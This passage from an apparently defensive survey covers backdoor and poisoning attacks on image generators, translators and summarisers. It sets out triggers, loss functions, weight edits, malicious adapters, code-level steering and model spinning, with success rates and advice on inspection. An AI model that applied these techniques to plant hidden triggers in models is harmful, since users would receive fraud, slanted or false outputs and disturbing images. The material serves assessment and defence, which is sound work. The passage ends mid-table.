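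CLIP's design may explain the first failure. Its text encoder works from left to right, so the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A trigger near the end cannot change the vectors for earlier words, which the denoiser still receives. The failure is only partial because the trigger does change its own vector and all later ones, including those that fill the unused space after a short prompt. Emojis at the end of a prompt worked reliably in the published examples. Even so, an assessor testing a suspected character should put it near the start of the prompt as well as at the end.

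They also left open whether other encoders are vulnerable, although they expected them to be. *TWIST* reports tests of Struppek and colleagues' method with "dog" as the trigger and "cat" as the target. The method succeeded on 91% of triggered prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 79% with the two-encoder model SDXL and none with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is still vulnerable to the attack introduced in *TWIST*, which edits the encoder's weights directly and succeeded on 98% of prompts. The older method may have failed on that model only because it needed different training settings.

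### The same encoder misdirects an image search

CLIP's text encoder is also used in search engines that find pictures matching a description. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 whole-prompt backdoors, without further changes, into a program that searches LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images. They searched 32 times for "A boat on a lake, oil painting", each time with a different trigger character in place of an o. The searches returned pictures close to the attacker's target prompts instead of boats.

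The demonstration used only one query, so it gives no success rate. But it does confirm that the backdoor is in the encoder and works without a denoiser. An organisation that finds a backdoored encoder in its image generator should look for other systems that use the same file.

### Do several encoders protect a model?

If only one of a model's three text encoders has a backdoor, the denoiser receives conflicting descriptions, and those from the clean encoders might outweigh the backdoored one. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in *Tuning Just Enough*. (This is a third Chen, who was not involved in the attacks on translators.) The model has two CLIP encoders, CLIP-L with 123 million parameters and CLIP-G with 695 million. Its third encoder, T5-XXL, comes from a language model and has more than 4.7 billion.

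The researchers trained a backdoor into each encoder separately with the teacher-student method. They then tried all seven combinations in which at least one encoder carried the backdoor. The trigger was a Cyrillic о, and they tested four kinds of target:

- Whole prompt: the picture shows a fixed scene, such as a white teapot.
- Style: the picture keeps its content but becomes, for example, a pencil sketch.
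- Object: a dog becomes a cat, a bird, sunglasses, a cup or a banana.
- Action: a person who should be pointing at an animal is instead holding, touching or kissing it.

For each kind of target, they looked for the smallest set of encoders that matched the success of attacking all three:

| Target | Smallest sufficient set | Success with that set | Success with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | All three | 98% | 98% |
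| Style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% | 100% |
| Object | CLIP-G alone | 100% | 100% |
| Action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 76% |

A clean encoder therefore gives some protection against whole-prompt attacks. With backdoors in only the two CLIP encoders, the attack succeeded on 70% of triggered prompts, which is well below 98% but would still be a serious fault in any product. The attack requires backdoors in all three encoders only to reach its highest success rate.

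The protection also depends on where the encoders come from. An attacker who distributes a whole generator can alter every encoder in it. A clean encoder helps mainly when a user replaces one component of an otherwise genuine generator.

### Why the targets need different encoders

The training of Stable Diffusion 3 helps to explain the results for whole-prompt attacks. During training, its developers hid each encoder's output from the image model 46.3% of the time, so that the finished model could work with any subset of the three. If they hid each one independently, T5-XXL was the only source of the prompt in about 11.5% of training examples:

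$$0.463 \times 0.463 \times 0.537 \approx 0.115$$

The model therefore learned to draw a scene from T5-XXL alone. If that encoder is clean, its output still describes the user's entire scene and competes with the attacker's description.

Changing a style, object or action creates less conflict, because the outputs of all the encoders are still consistent about the rest of the picture. The CLIP encoders also seem to have the most influence over ordinary subjects. When the developers had people compare pictures made with and without T5-XXL, those made without it won 46% of comparisons on following the prompt, close to an even split, but only 38% on drawing written text. So T5-XXL matters most for detailed scenes and spelling, which aren't involved in replacing a dog with a cat.

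It is less clear why backdooring CLIP-G alone was enough to replace an object when two clean encoders still represented a dog. The test may partly explain this result. A classifier checked whether the new object was in the picture, but the study does not describe a check that the dog had gone, so a dog wearing sunglasses could have counted as a successful replacement. The test for whole-prompt attacks has a similar gap, because it asked a question-answering model only whether the target scene was present.

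Actions were the hardest target, with a success rate of about 76% even when all three encoders carried the backdoor. Chen, Jeong and colleagues suggest that an interaction between two figures depends partly on how the image model arranges them, which the encoders don't fully control. Their measurements fit this explanation. Pictures from the attacked model had a CLIP similarity of about 23 to the target prompt. The clean model is listed at 23.18, which seems to be its score when given the target prompt directly. If so, the backdoor reproduces the effect of the target prompt almost perfectly, and the remaining failures come from the generator's difficulty drawing the action or from the judge's mistakes.

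### How far to trust the percentages

The test sets were small. The whole-prompt and style attacks used 50 captions for each target, so one picture changes a target's score by two percentage points. There were five whole-prompt targets, four styles, five objects and three actions. The gap between 70% and 98% is too large to be chance, but a difference of one or two points could be. The object and action prompts were simple sentences written by ChatGPT, such as "a dog on the sofa". Longer prompts with several subjects might give the clean encoders more influence.

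The results depend on the model. *TWIST* describes an attack on FLUX.1, a generator with one CLIP encoder and one T5 encoder. Editing only the T5 encoder turned dogs into cats in 95% of pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3, editing a single CLIP encoder was enough for the same swap. An assessor therefore can't clear a generator by checking only its CLIP encoders or only its largest encoder.

Clean performance changed little in Stable Diffusion 3. The FID rose from 24.46 for the clean model to 25.99 with whole-prompt backdoors in all three encoders, the largest loss of quality among the four targets. Attacks with smaller changes stayed closer to the clean score. The difference would be hard to notice without a clean copy for comparison.

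### A small adapter is enough

Training all three encoders means adjusting about 5.6 billion parameters. Chen, Jeong and colleagues found that the attacker can avoid almost all of this work by training an adapter (LoRA) for each encoder. An adapter leaves an original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose that $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. The attacker then trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The researchers added such matrices to the attention and feed-forward layers of the encoders they had identified as sufficient:

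| Target | Success, all parameters of all three encoders | Success, adapters | Parameters in the adapters | Share of all encoder parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million | 0.20% |
| Style | 100% | 100% | 8.06 million | 0.14% |
| Object | 100% | 99% | 6.32 million | 0.11% |
| Action | 76% | 77% | 8.06 million | 0.14% |

The adapters matched full training in every case, probably because a backdoor requires only a small change, a new response to one character, and most of what the encoder has learned can stay the same. At two bytes per parameter, the largest set of adapters would take up about 23 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for the encoders.

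The team also tested adapters on older models, with one target for each kind of attack. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, all three attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time. On SDXL, the whole-prompt attack succeeded on 94% of triggered prompts, and the object and style attacks succeeded on 100%. Full training with Struppek and colleagues' method replaced the object on SDXL in 98% of cases, whereas *TWIST* reports 79% for its own dog-to-cat test. Such differences between laboratories are a good reason not to rank attacks whose success rates are only a few percentage points apart.

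An adapter can alter the text encoders as well as the image model, though many people think of it as a way to change the image model's style. An assessor should therefore list which parts of the system each adapter changes. An attacker can also merge an adapter into the encoder's weights before publishing them. There is then no separate file to find, and only a comparison with the original encoder will reveal the change.

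### Newer generators often have one large encoder

Some developers have since replaced the group of encoders with a single large model. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen-Image processes its prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, an existing model for text and pictures. Black Forest Labs (2025) built its FLUX.2 generators around a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. These designs have no second text encoder to counteract a backdoored one, so they lack whatever protection Stable Diffusion 3 gained from its clean encoders.

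A model with 24 billion parameters is much more expensive to train than CLIP's encoder, but the results with adapters suggest that cost alone won't stop an attacker. Neither Struppek and colleagues nor Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested an encoder of this kind. Like CLIP, these encoders are vulnerable because they are general-purpose models that many systems reuse.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without training the encoder, by changing the source code that runs it. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes such backdoors in the CLIP and T5 encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. An assessor should therefore compare the code, as well as the weights, with the publisher's originals.

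## Other ways to backdoor an image generator

Besides tampering with the text encoder, an attacker can backdoor an image generator by poisoning the captioned images it is trained on, altering the denoiser, publishing a malicious adapter or changing the code that runs the model. These attacks leave traces in different files, so an assessor who has cleared one component still has to check the others.

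### Poisoned image–caption pairs

To poison an image generator's training data, an attacker adds a trigger to some captions and pairs them with pictures showing the payload. Researchers often compare new attacks with BadT2I (Zhai and colleagues, 2023). BadT2I's three payloads add a patch to the corner of the picture, replace one object with another, or change the style, according to *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024). Its triggers include an invisible zero-width space and the sentence "I like this photo.", according to *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026).

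Researchers class BadT2I as data poisoning, but planting data may not be enough to reproduce it. Its abstract, which Paper Digest reprints, mentions a regularisation loss that protects performance on clean inputs. Someone who only posts pictures online cannot change the developer's training loss, so the published attack better fits an attacker who fine-tunes a model and shares the result. It is also unclear which model files would change, because Jiang and colleagues write that BadT2I trains the text encoder and the denoiser together but list it under the denoiser alone when comparing training times. An assessor should therefore compare both the text encoder and the denoiser with the originals.

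Other teams had only moderate success with BadT2I. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked on 75.2% of triggered prompts, while *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.6%. The two teams used different tests, which may explain some of the gap.

### Captions that match their pictures

A poisoned pair in which the caption describes a dog and the picture shows something else is easy to find, because software can check whether captions and pictures agree. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids the mismatch. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the attacker prepares the data in four steps:

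1. Replace the main noun in a caption with a synonym, such as "female" for "woman".
2. Rewrite the caption in a fixed sentence structure, for example "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy".
3. Change the picture very slightly, so that it looks the same to people but moves toward a picture of the payload in the generator's latent space.
4. Add unaltered pictures whose captions have only the synonym or only the sentence structure, so that the model learns to require both.

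The third step looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert z_s + \delta - z_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the latent versions of the original picture and the payload picture. The limit $\epsilon$, set to 0.10, applies to every number in the latent image, which keeps the change hard to see.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 3,300 clean pairs, 50 poisoned pairs and 300 pairs with half of the trigger. In the three scenarios, the backdoor replaced a woman with a nude woman, tableware with a handgun, and a person with a skeleton. On average, human judges counted 97.2% of triggered pictures as successes. When three people inspected a mixture of 50 poisoned and 150 clean pairs, they identified none of the poisoned pairs.

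Without the pairs that contain half of the trigger, the synonym alone set off the backdoor 80.1% of the time and the sentence structure alone 86.6%. With them, these rates fell to 1.9% and 4.7%. The attacker therefore has to plant 350 pairs (9.6% of this training set) rather than 50. The model also went through the data 50 times. The experiment is good evidence about small fine-tuning sets, but it doesn't show that 350 pairs would work among the millions used to train a generator from scratch.

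### Poisoning without a separate trigger

Nightshade (Shan et al., 2024) also uses pictures that appear to match their captions. It is meant to protect copyright by spoiling a particular concept in models that train on the altered pictures. An ordinary word in the prompt is enough to produce the wrong picture, so Nightshade is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, and routine tests of the affected concept should reveal it.

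Some poisoning affects prompts that have nothing to do with the payload. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, 2025) adds a logo to training pictures, and a model trained on them reproduces the logo in new pictures without any trigger in the prompt. The experiments covered 14 logos. Comparing prompts with and without a suspected trigger would show no difference, so an assessor should also look for details that recur in pictures generated from ordinary prompts.

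### Retraining the denoiser

An attacker who controls the text encoder can choose which prompt the denoiser receives but cannot make it reproduce one exact picture. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason to attack the denoiser as well. VillanDiffusion (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) is a set of methods for training backdoors into diffusion models. In the version that *Backdoor Sentinel* tests, the nonsense word "migmnekko" makes the model replace the whole requested image with a picture of a hacker.

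The attacker needs the model's weights, some training pictures and a way to distribute the altered model. Jiang and colleagues report 28 minutes of training to attack the text encoder alone, 51 minutes for the denoiser alone and 176 minutes for both together. These times depend heavily on the settings, since Struppek and colleagues needed only about 100 seconds for the encoder. *STEDiff* (Pan, 2026) reports a method that plants backdoors up to 15 times faster and uses 82% less graphics memory. The computation required is therefore a poor reason to rule out this kind of attack.

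Retraining can change any of the denoiser's weights, of which Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million. A checksum will show that the file differs from the original, but legitimate fine-tuning changes the file too.

### Personalisation from a few pictures

Users often teach a generator a new subject, such as their own dog, from a handful of photographs. Two common methods are DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model, and Textual Inversion, which stores the new subject as a word embedding. Huang and colleagues (2024) used both to plant backdoors. The attacker trains on a few pictures of the payload and ties them to a trigger phrase. For example, the trigger "\<dog-toy\>" can make the model draw a toy instead of a dog.

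This approach needs far fewer pictures than BadT2I, but its results are less reliable than those of the best attacks. Lyu and colleagues measured a success rate of 82.5%, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured 74.5%. A backdoor made with DreamBooth changes the model's weights, but one made with Textual Inversion may leave only an extra embedding, so an assessor should list any words added to the vocabulary.

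### Editing the cross-attention weights

EvilEdit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024 with the subtitle "Backdooring text-to-image diffusion models in one second", requires neither training nor data, as *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) notes. It changes the two matrices through which the denoiser reads the prompt. In each cross-attention layer, the denoiser multiplies the text embeddings $c$ by a matrix $W_k$ to get the keys and by $W_v$ to get the values. EvilEdit calculates new matrices, marked with a prime, such that

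$$W'_k\, c_{\text{trigger}} \approx W_k\, c_{\text{target}}, \qquad W'_v\, c_{\text{trigger}} \approx W_v\, c_{\text{target}}$$

The text encoder still produces the correct embedding for the trigger, but the denoiser processes it as if it were the target's embedding. A test of the encoder alone would find nothing wrong. The attacker can calculate the new weights directly from a formula instead of adjusting them over many training steps.

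In one example, the phrase "beautiful dog", which a user could easily type by chance, produces a zebra. The edit changes about 19.2 million numbers, or 2.2% of the denoiser. Lyu and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 98.3% of triggered prompts, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues reported 100%. Anyone comparing the edited denoiser with the original should find changes concentrated in the cross-attention matrices.

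### A trigger defined by meaning

Testing a list of suspicious words doesn't work if the trigger has no fixed wording. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sentence structure as the trigger in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. Chen, Jiang and colleagues went further by using a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. A user who describes that scene in other words can still activate the backdoor.

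They wrote 11 descriptions of the scene and edited the same cross-attention matrices as EvilEdit, this time over 800 training steps. For each matrix, the training minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W' c_i - W c_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_j \lVert W' r_j - W r_j \rVert^2$$

$W$ is the original matrix and $W'$ the edited one. The $c_i$ are the embeddings of the 11 descriptions, and the $r_j$ are the embeddings of fragments that describe only part of the scene. The first sum links the complete scene to the target. The second keeps the model's response to the fragments unchanged.

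The method works because CLIP gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, so an edit that affects 11 descriptions also affects others that mean nearly the same thing. The researchers tested 100 new descriptions written by GPT-5, such as "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly", and all of them activated the backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five pairs of triggers and targets, the average success rate was 99.94% on that model and 99.63% on SDXL.

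The weak point is that incomplete descriptions can also activate it. With $\lambda = 0$, fragments of the scene set off the backdoor 77.78% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85% in SDXL. With $\lambda = 0.5$, these rates fell to 3.04% and 5.72%. But complete sentences that leave out one part of the scene are a harder test, and the rates were often higher:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
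|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0% |
| Scene missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | 0% | 2.0% |
| Similar scene | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0% | 0% |

An assessor who gets one strange picture should therefore reword the prompt, then remove its subject, action, object and setting one at a time. A trigger of this kind should survive rewording and weaken as parts of the scene are removed, whereas a fixed-word trigger would stop working once its word is gone.

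The edit also changes ordinary pictures. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, the edited model's clean outputs scored 0.33 against the original model's, compared with 0.18 for Struppek and colleagues' encoder attack and 0.19 for EvilEdit. This change did not show up in FID, which was slightly better for the edited model than for the original. Further training on clean pictures does not reliably remove the backdoor, because the attack's success rate stayed above 90% after both full and adapter fine-tuning.

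### Adapters that pose as ordinary add-ons

People download image adapters to draw a particular object or imitate a style, and the most popular ones have hundreds of thousands of downloads. Lyu and colleagues made adapters that work as described unless the user adds an ordinary adjective to the prompt. One adapter for drawing cars produces a cat when the user asks for a "cool car". Because the backdoor is in the adapter, the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to replace their base model.

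Simply training an adapter on poisoned pictures did not work. It succeeded only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. "Car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings, and an adapter has too few parameters to easily learn very different pictures for them. Lyu and colleagues therefore added a loss that moves the trigger's embedding directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = (1 - s_p)^2 + (1 + s_n)^2$$

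Here $s_p$ is the trigger's cosine similarity to the target ("cat"), and $s_n$ is its similarity to the ordinary concept ("car"). The loss falls as the trigger moves toward "cat" and away from "car". If the weight on this loss is too high, the plain word "car" also starts to produce cats.

They also gave poisoned images more weight at the noisiest denoising steps, which determine an image's overall layout. At their preferred setting, a poisoned example counted six times as much as a clean one at the noisiest step.

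The finished adapters succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over three targets. All 5,000 test pictures for each target came from a single prompt, "a photo of a cool car", so the test doesn't show how well the trigger works in longer prompts. The poison rate was 30%, but the paper doesn't report the number of images.

The style adapters are more worrying. Their trigger was "high-quality", a phrase that people often add to prompts hoping for better pictures. The payloads were six kinds of disturbing content, including nudity, gore and self-harm. Success rates ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% across six art styles. An assessor who tests an adapter only with the example prompts on its download page could miss the backdoor, so the tests should also include prompts with common adjectives and quality terms.

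Users often combine adapters, which weakens these backdoors without removing them. With four malicious adapters loaded together, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. Image quality also fell. Removing the adapter removes the backdoor, unless someone has already merged the adapter into the model.

### Two parts that work only together

Some developers take a text encoder from one source and a denoiser from another. Jiang and colleagues designed a backdoor for this case that is split between the two parts. They trained the encoder to respond to a trigger by replacing one vector in its output with a signal vector whose elements are all 2. They trained the denoiser to produce the payload when it receives this signal. The backdoor needs both parts because a clean encoder never produces the signal and a clean denoiser has not learned to respond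 to it.

The paper places the signal in the first vector of the encoder's output. But in CLIP, the first vector belongs to a start marker and is the same for every prompt, so the researchers may have meant the vector of the first word.

They used 256 image–caption pairs and tested mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One payload was a fixed cartoon, and they measured success with SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. The score was about 0.94 when both the encoder and the denoiser were backdoored, but 0.11 when only the denoiser was. Another payload, a Van Gogh style, appeared in about 94% of triggered pictures. The attack also worked on nine combinations of three encoders and three denoisers, including Waifu Diffusion, a model for anime pictures.

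This attacker has to get two files into the same system, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but also makes the backdoor harder to find. Testing each file with a trusted version of the other would not reveal the backdoor, so an assessor has to test the exact combination that users will run.

### Backdoors in the model's code

All the attacks above change data or weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* instead adds a few lines to the program that runs the text encoder. At one layer, the code computes

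$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = \phi(x) + T(x)\, s$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's normal output. $T(x)$ is approximately 1 if the trigger is in the prompt and approximately 0 otherwise. The vector $s$ steers the output toward the payload. To find it, the researchers ran two sets of prompts through the encoder, one with the payload's subject and one without it, and subtracted the average outputs:

$$s = \lambda\,(\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}})$$

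The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. The code adds this vector to the normal output, so the picture can keep much of the requested scene.

The trigger was a Cyrillic о in the word "of", and the payloads were nudity and violence. On 10,481 ordinary captions, the share of pictures that an image-checking model classified as containing nudity rose from less than 1% to 19.3% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 46.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 90.5% for FLUX.1. For violence, the rates with the trigger were 27.0%, 52.4% and 91.4%. The researchers suggest that the T5 encoders in the two newer models strengthen the effect, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

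Without the trigger, the added term is practically zero, so clean performance does not change. Fine-tuning won't disable the trigger check, because the check has no trainable parameters. However, the vector $s$ is stored in the weights file as an entry that the original file lacks, which would be a useful clue to the backdoor.

Reading the code is an unreliable way to find a backdoor. The researchers gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the code for two other models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor took up 1% to 1.5% of each file. Nobody raised a security concern in the first 15 minutes, and most preferred the backdoored versions. After they were warned and given five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. The group was small, but it had an easier task than a real reviewer, who would first have to find the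 right file. A reviewer who has the publisher's original can use software to list every changed line, and then only has to explain those changes.

### Several attackers, one model

People often download a generator, modify it and share it again, so one model may collect backdoors from several attackers. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attackers who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another. Each attacker had a separate set of swaps, such as a sandwich in place of sunglasses, and the eight sets totalled between 50 and 500 swaps. The researchers ran the experiment with six methods, and all eight attackers used the same method each time.

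The figures below are based on human judgements of pictures from one of the three test collections. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that still produced the right picture.

| Method | Attack success, 50 swaps | Attack success, 500 swaps | Clean accuracy, 50 swaps | Clean accuracy, 500 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78.3% | 25.8% | 60.1% | 22.4% |
| Struppek and colleagues' encoder attack | 74.2% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% |
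| BAGM | 67.5% | 58.6% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 29.7% |
| Nightshade | 81.8% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 59.1% |
| Hydra | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |

BAGM is an earlier attack with versions for the tokenizer, the text encoder and the denoiser. Hydra is the researchers' own method.

The judges saw only 100 pictures per model, so gaps of a few points mean little. EvilEdit's results are identical for all three test collections, which suggests that the researchers measured them only once. VillanDiffusion failed completely here, although Chen, Jiang and colleagues report 90.8% success. A method built to produce one fixed picture may be poorly suited to dozens of separate swaps. The broad pattern is still believable, because the attackers keep changing the same weights, so each new backdoor can damage earlier ones and the model's ordinary behaviour.

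To reduce this interference, Hydra first searches for rare words that move a prompt toward the target without disturbing other concepts. It then trains the encoder and denoiser on clean prompts, triggered prompts, and prompts in which the trigger appears in an unrelated context with an unchanged picture. The last kind teaches the model to respond only when the trigger appears with its assigned concept. An assessor who tests a suspicious word should therefore try it with many different nouns, placing it directly before each one, since Hydra worked best with the trigger in that position.

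The researchers also applied six attacks to the same model in turn. When Hydra came first, its success rate was 89.2% after the other five attacks, compared with 93.4% when it came fourth and 97.9% when it came last.

Later modifications by other people therefore don't reliably remove a backdoor. But a model that many people have modified is worth inspecting if it draws ordinary objects badly, because competing backdoors may have caused the damage.

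### Which generators researchers have tested

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Researchers have also tested malicious adapters and meaning-based triggers on SDXL. Hydra had success rates of 96.6% on SDXL and 94.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The defence study *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also includes Stable Diffusion 3.5. The code backdoor is the only attack in this group with results on FLUX.1, although *TWIST* tested encoder attacks on FLUX.1, and Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested them on Stable Diffusion 3. Outside the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists tests of BAGM on Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF.

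None of these studies reports testing image generation in a general-purpose chat model. The code-backdoor study includes two chat models that accept images, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA, but tests them only on answering questions.

### The routes compared

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Reported cost | What it can change | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs with matching captions | A place in the training data | 50 poisoned pairs and 300 supporting ones | The main subject | Captions with repeated wording or structure, and the original pictures |
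| Retrained denoiser | Weights, and a way to share the model | 51 minutes in one comparison | A patch, an object, a style or the whole picture | Denoiser weights |
| Personalisation | Weights or an added embedding, and a way to share them | A few pictures | Usually one object | Model weights and added vocabulary |
| Edited cross-attention, fixed phrase | Weights, and a way to share the model | About one second, no data | Usually one object | Key and value matrices |
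| Edited cross-attention, trigger by meaning | Weights, and a way to share the model | 11 descriptions and 800 training steps | A scene with several subjects | Key and value matrices, and responses to reworded prompts |
| Malicious adapter | A page on a model-sharing site | A small training set, 30% of it poisoned | An object, or disturbing content in a chosen style | Every adapter, tested with common adjectives |
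| Two customised parts | Both the encoder and the denoiser | 256 pairs and 63 minutes | A fixed picture or a style | The exact combination in use |
| Model code | The code that users download with the model | Two sets of prompts, no training | Added content, such as nudity or violence | Changed lines of code and extra entries in the weights file |

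## What users receive when a backdoor is triggered

A triggered backdoor can send users to a fraudulent website, give them false information, expose them to abuse or propaganda, show them violent or sexual images, or slant an output that otherwise looks normal. Users notice some of these payloads immediately, but to notice the others they would have to compare the output with the source text or with facts they already know. People often use a translator or a chatbot because they can't make this comparison themselves.

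### Fraud, false statements, abuse and disturbing images

Li and colleagues planted a French sentence in translations, sending readers to "our website" for information about the election. A payload like this could lead to fraud, because whoever controls the site could ask visitors for passwords or payment details. A bilingual reader would see that the sentence isn't in the English source. Someone who reads only French would have to notice that it doesn't fit the surrounding text, which is easy in a recipe but hard in a news report about an election.

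An altered statement is even harder to notice. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, made a German–English model translate "help refugees" as "stop refugees". In one output, the model changed EU money to help refugees from the Central African Republic into money "to stop refugees". The sentence is grammatical and sounds like a real policy, so a reader who doesn't know German could not detect the change. The model still correctly translated a sentence about helping immigrants and another about refugees' human rights, so a few spot checks would probably miss the backdoor.

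Users may also be unable to recognize a false answer. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* describes two models that answer questions about pictures. When the trigger "car" was present, they identified other companies' cars as BMWs in almost all of 7,517 photographs. Anyone who knows cars would spot the mistake, but people who ask because they don't know will probably believe the answer. In another experiment, the trigger made both models judge harmful pictures to be harmless. A website that used such a model as a filter would show those pictures to visitors who had never used the model.

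Chen and colleagues planted a slur and a sentence praising fascism in German translations. A reader of German would recognise either immediately, but the person who requests a translation often can't read it. A shop that translates its replies to foreign customers could insult them and learn of it only from their complaints.

Violent and sexual images are also obvious, but a user who notices one has already seen it. Struppek and colleagues warn that even one such image can affect some people, depending on their age, character and cultural background. The code backdoor that adds nudity or violence to pictures is triggered by a Cyrillic о, so the user sees nothing unusual in the prompt that would explain the picture.

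### Spinning: the task done with a chosen slant

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes a language model that wrote negative text after the phrase "Apple iPhone", such as "is just not a very great device". In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) developed a general method for such attacks, called model spinning. When the input contains a trigger name, a spun model still summarises or translates the text, but gives the output a sentiment or stance that the attacker chose.

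*Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021), the first version of their work, compares summaries of the same articles with and without the trigger. For an article about floods in Bavaria, the normal summary reports that about 1,000 people were evacuated, while the spun one reports that firefighters rescued four farmers. The rescue is in the article, so the spun summary is slanted but not false. For an article about a company takeover, the normal summary gives the price as "an undisclosed sum", while the spun one gives it as £1.5 billion, which looks invented. Someone reading only the summary would not notice either change, and checking each statement against the article would expose only the price.

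When a backdoor plants a fixed sentence unrelated to the input, an investigator who has seen the sentence once can search for it in other outputs. Spinning leaves no fixed text to search for, because the attacker defines success by a test that many different outputs can pass, such as whether a classifier rates the output as positive.

Spin works only if the input allows several acceptable outputs, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude classifiers and other tasks with a single correct answer. By the same reasoning, an attacker has plenty of room for spin when a chatbot describes a company, but almost none when an extractive question-answering model has to find a date.

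### The training objective for spinning

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov connect a second model, such as a sentiment classifier, to the output of the model they are attacking. They keep the classifier fixed and train the attacked model to produce text that gets the desired rating. Ordinary data poisoning would require a favourable summary for each of many articles that mention the chosen name. For a new product or politician, such summaries don't exist, and writing them by hand would take too long.

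The classifier needs words as input, but during training the summariser produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Choosing the most probable word would break the calculation that shows training how to adjust the weights. The researchers avoid this by giving the classifier a "pseudo-word":

$$e = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta(x))\, W$$

Here $\theta(x)$ contains the summariser's scores for all possible words, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $W$ contains the classifier's embedding of each word. The pseudo-word is the average of these embeddings, weighted by probability. Suppose that the next word has a 60% chance of being "large" and a 40% chance of being "magnificent". The pseudo-word then lies between the two, and putting more weight on "magnificent" would lower the classifier's loss by making the text more positive. Training can therefore teach the summariser to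 favour positive words that suit the context instead of inserting one fixed word.

The complete loss has four parts:

$$\ell = \alpha L_{\text{task}}(x,y) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{spin}}(x^*,z) + \frac{1}{c}\left[\alpha L_{\text{task}}(x^*,\tilde{y}) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{spin}}(x,\bar{z})\right]$$

Here $x$ is an article and $y$ is its reference summary. $x^*$ is the article with the trigger name inserted, and $\tilde{y}$ is the corresponding summary. $z$ is the desired sentiment and $\bar{z}$ is its opposite. The first term rewards good summaries of ordinary articles, and the second rewards the desired sentiment when the trigger is present. The third keeps triggered summaries close to the reference, and the fourth keeps the spin out of summaries of ordinary articles. The weight $\alpha$ balances task and spin, and $c$ reduces the influence of the last two terms.

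To make $x^*$ and $\tilde{y}$, the researchers replace a name that occurs in both the article and its summary with the trigger in both places. If they changed only the article, the model would learn to leave the name out of its summaries.

In an experiment without the last two terms, nearly every triggered output passed the sentiment test, but overlap with the reference summaries fell almost to zero, so the model had stopped summarising.

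### How well spinning worked

The main experiments used BART, a model with 140 million parameters, and 204,045 BBC articles for training. The trigger was "Bolshevik", except in translation, where the triggers were German and Russian abbreviations for the Soviet Union. The table gives the share of outputs that a classifier judged to have the chosen property.

| Task and chosen property | Original model | Spun model with trigger |
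|---|---|---|
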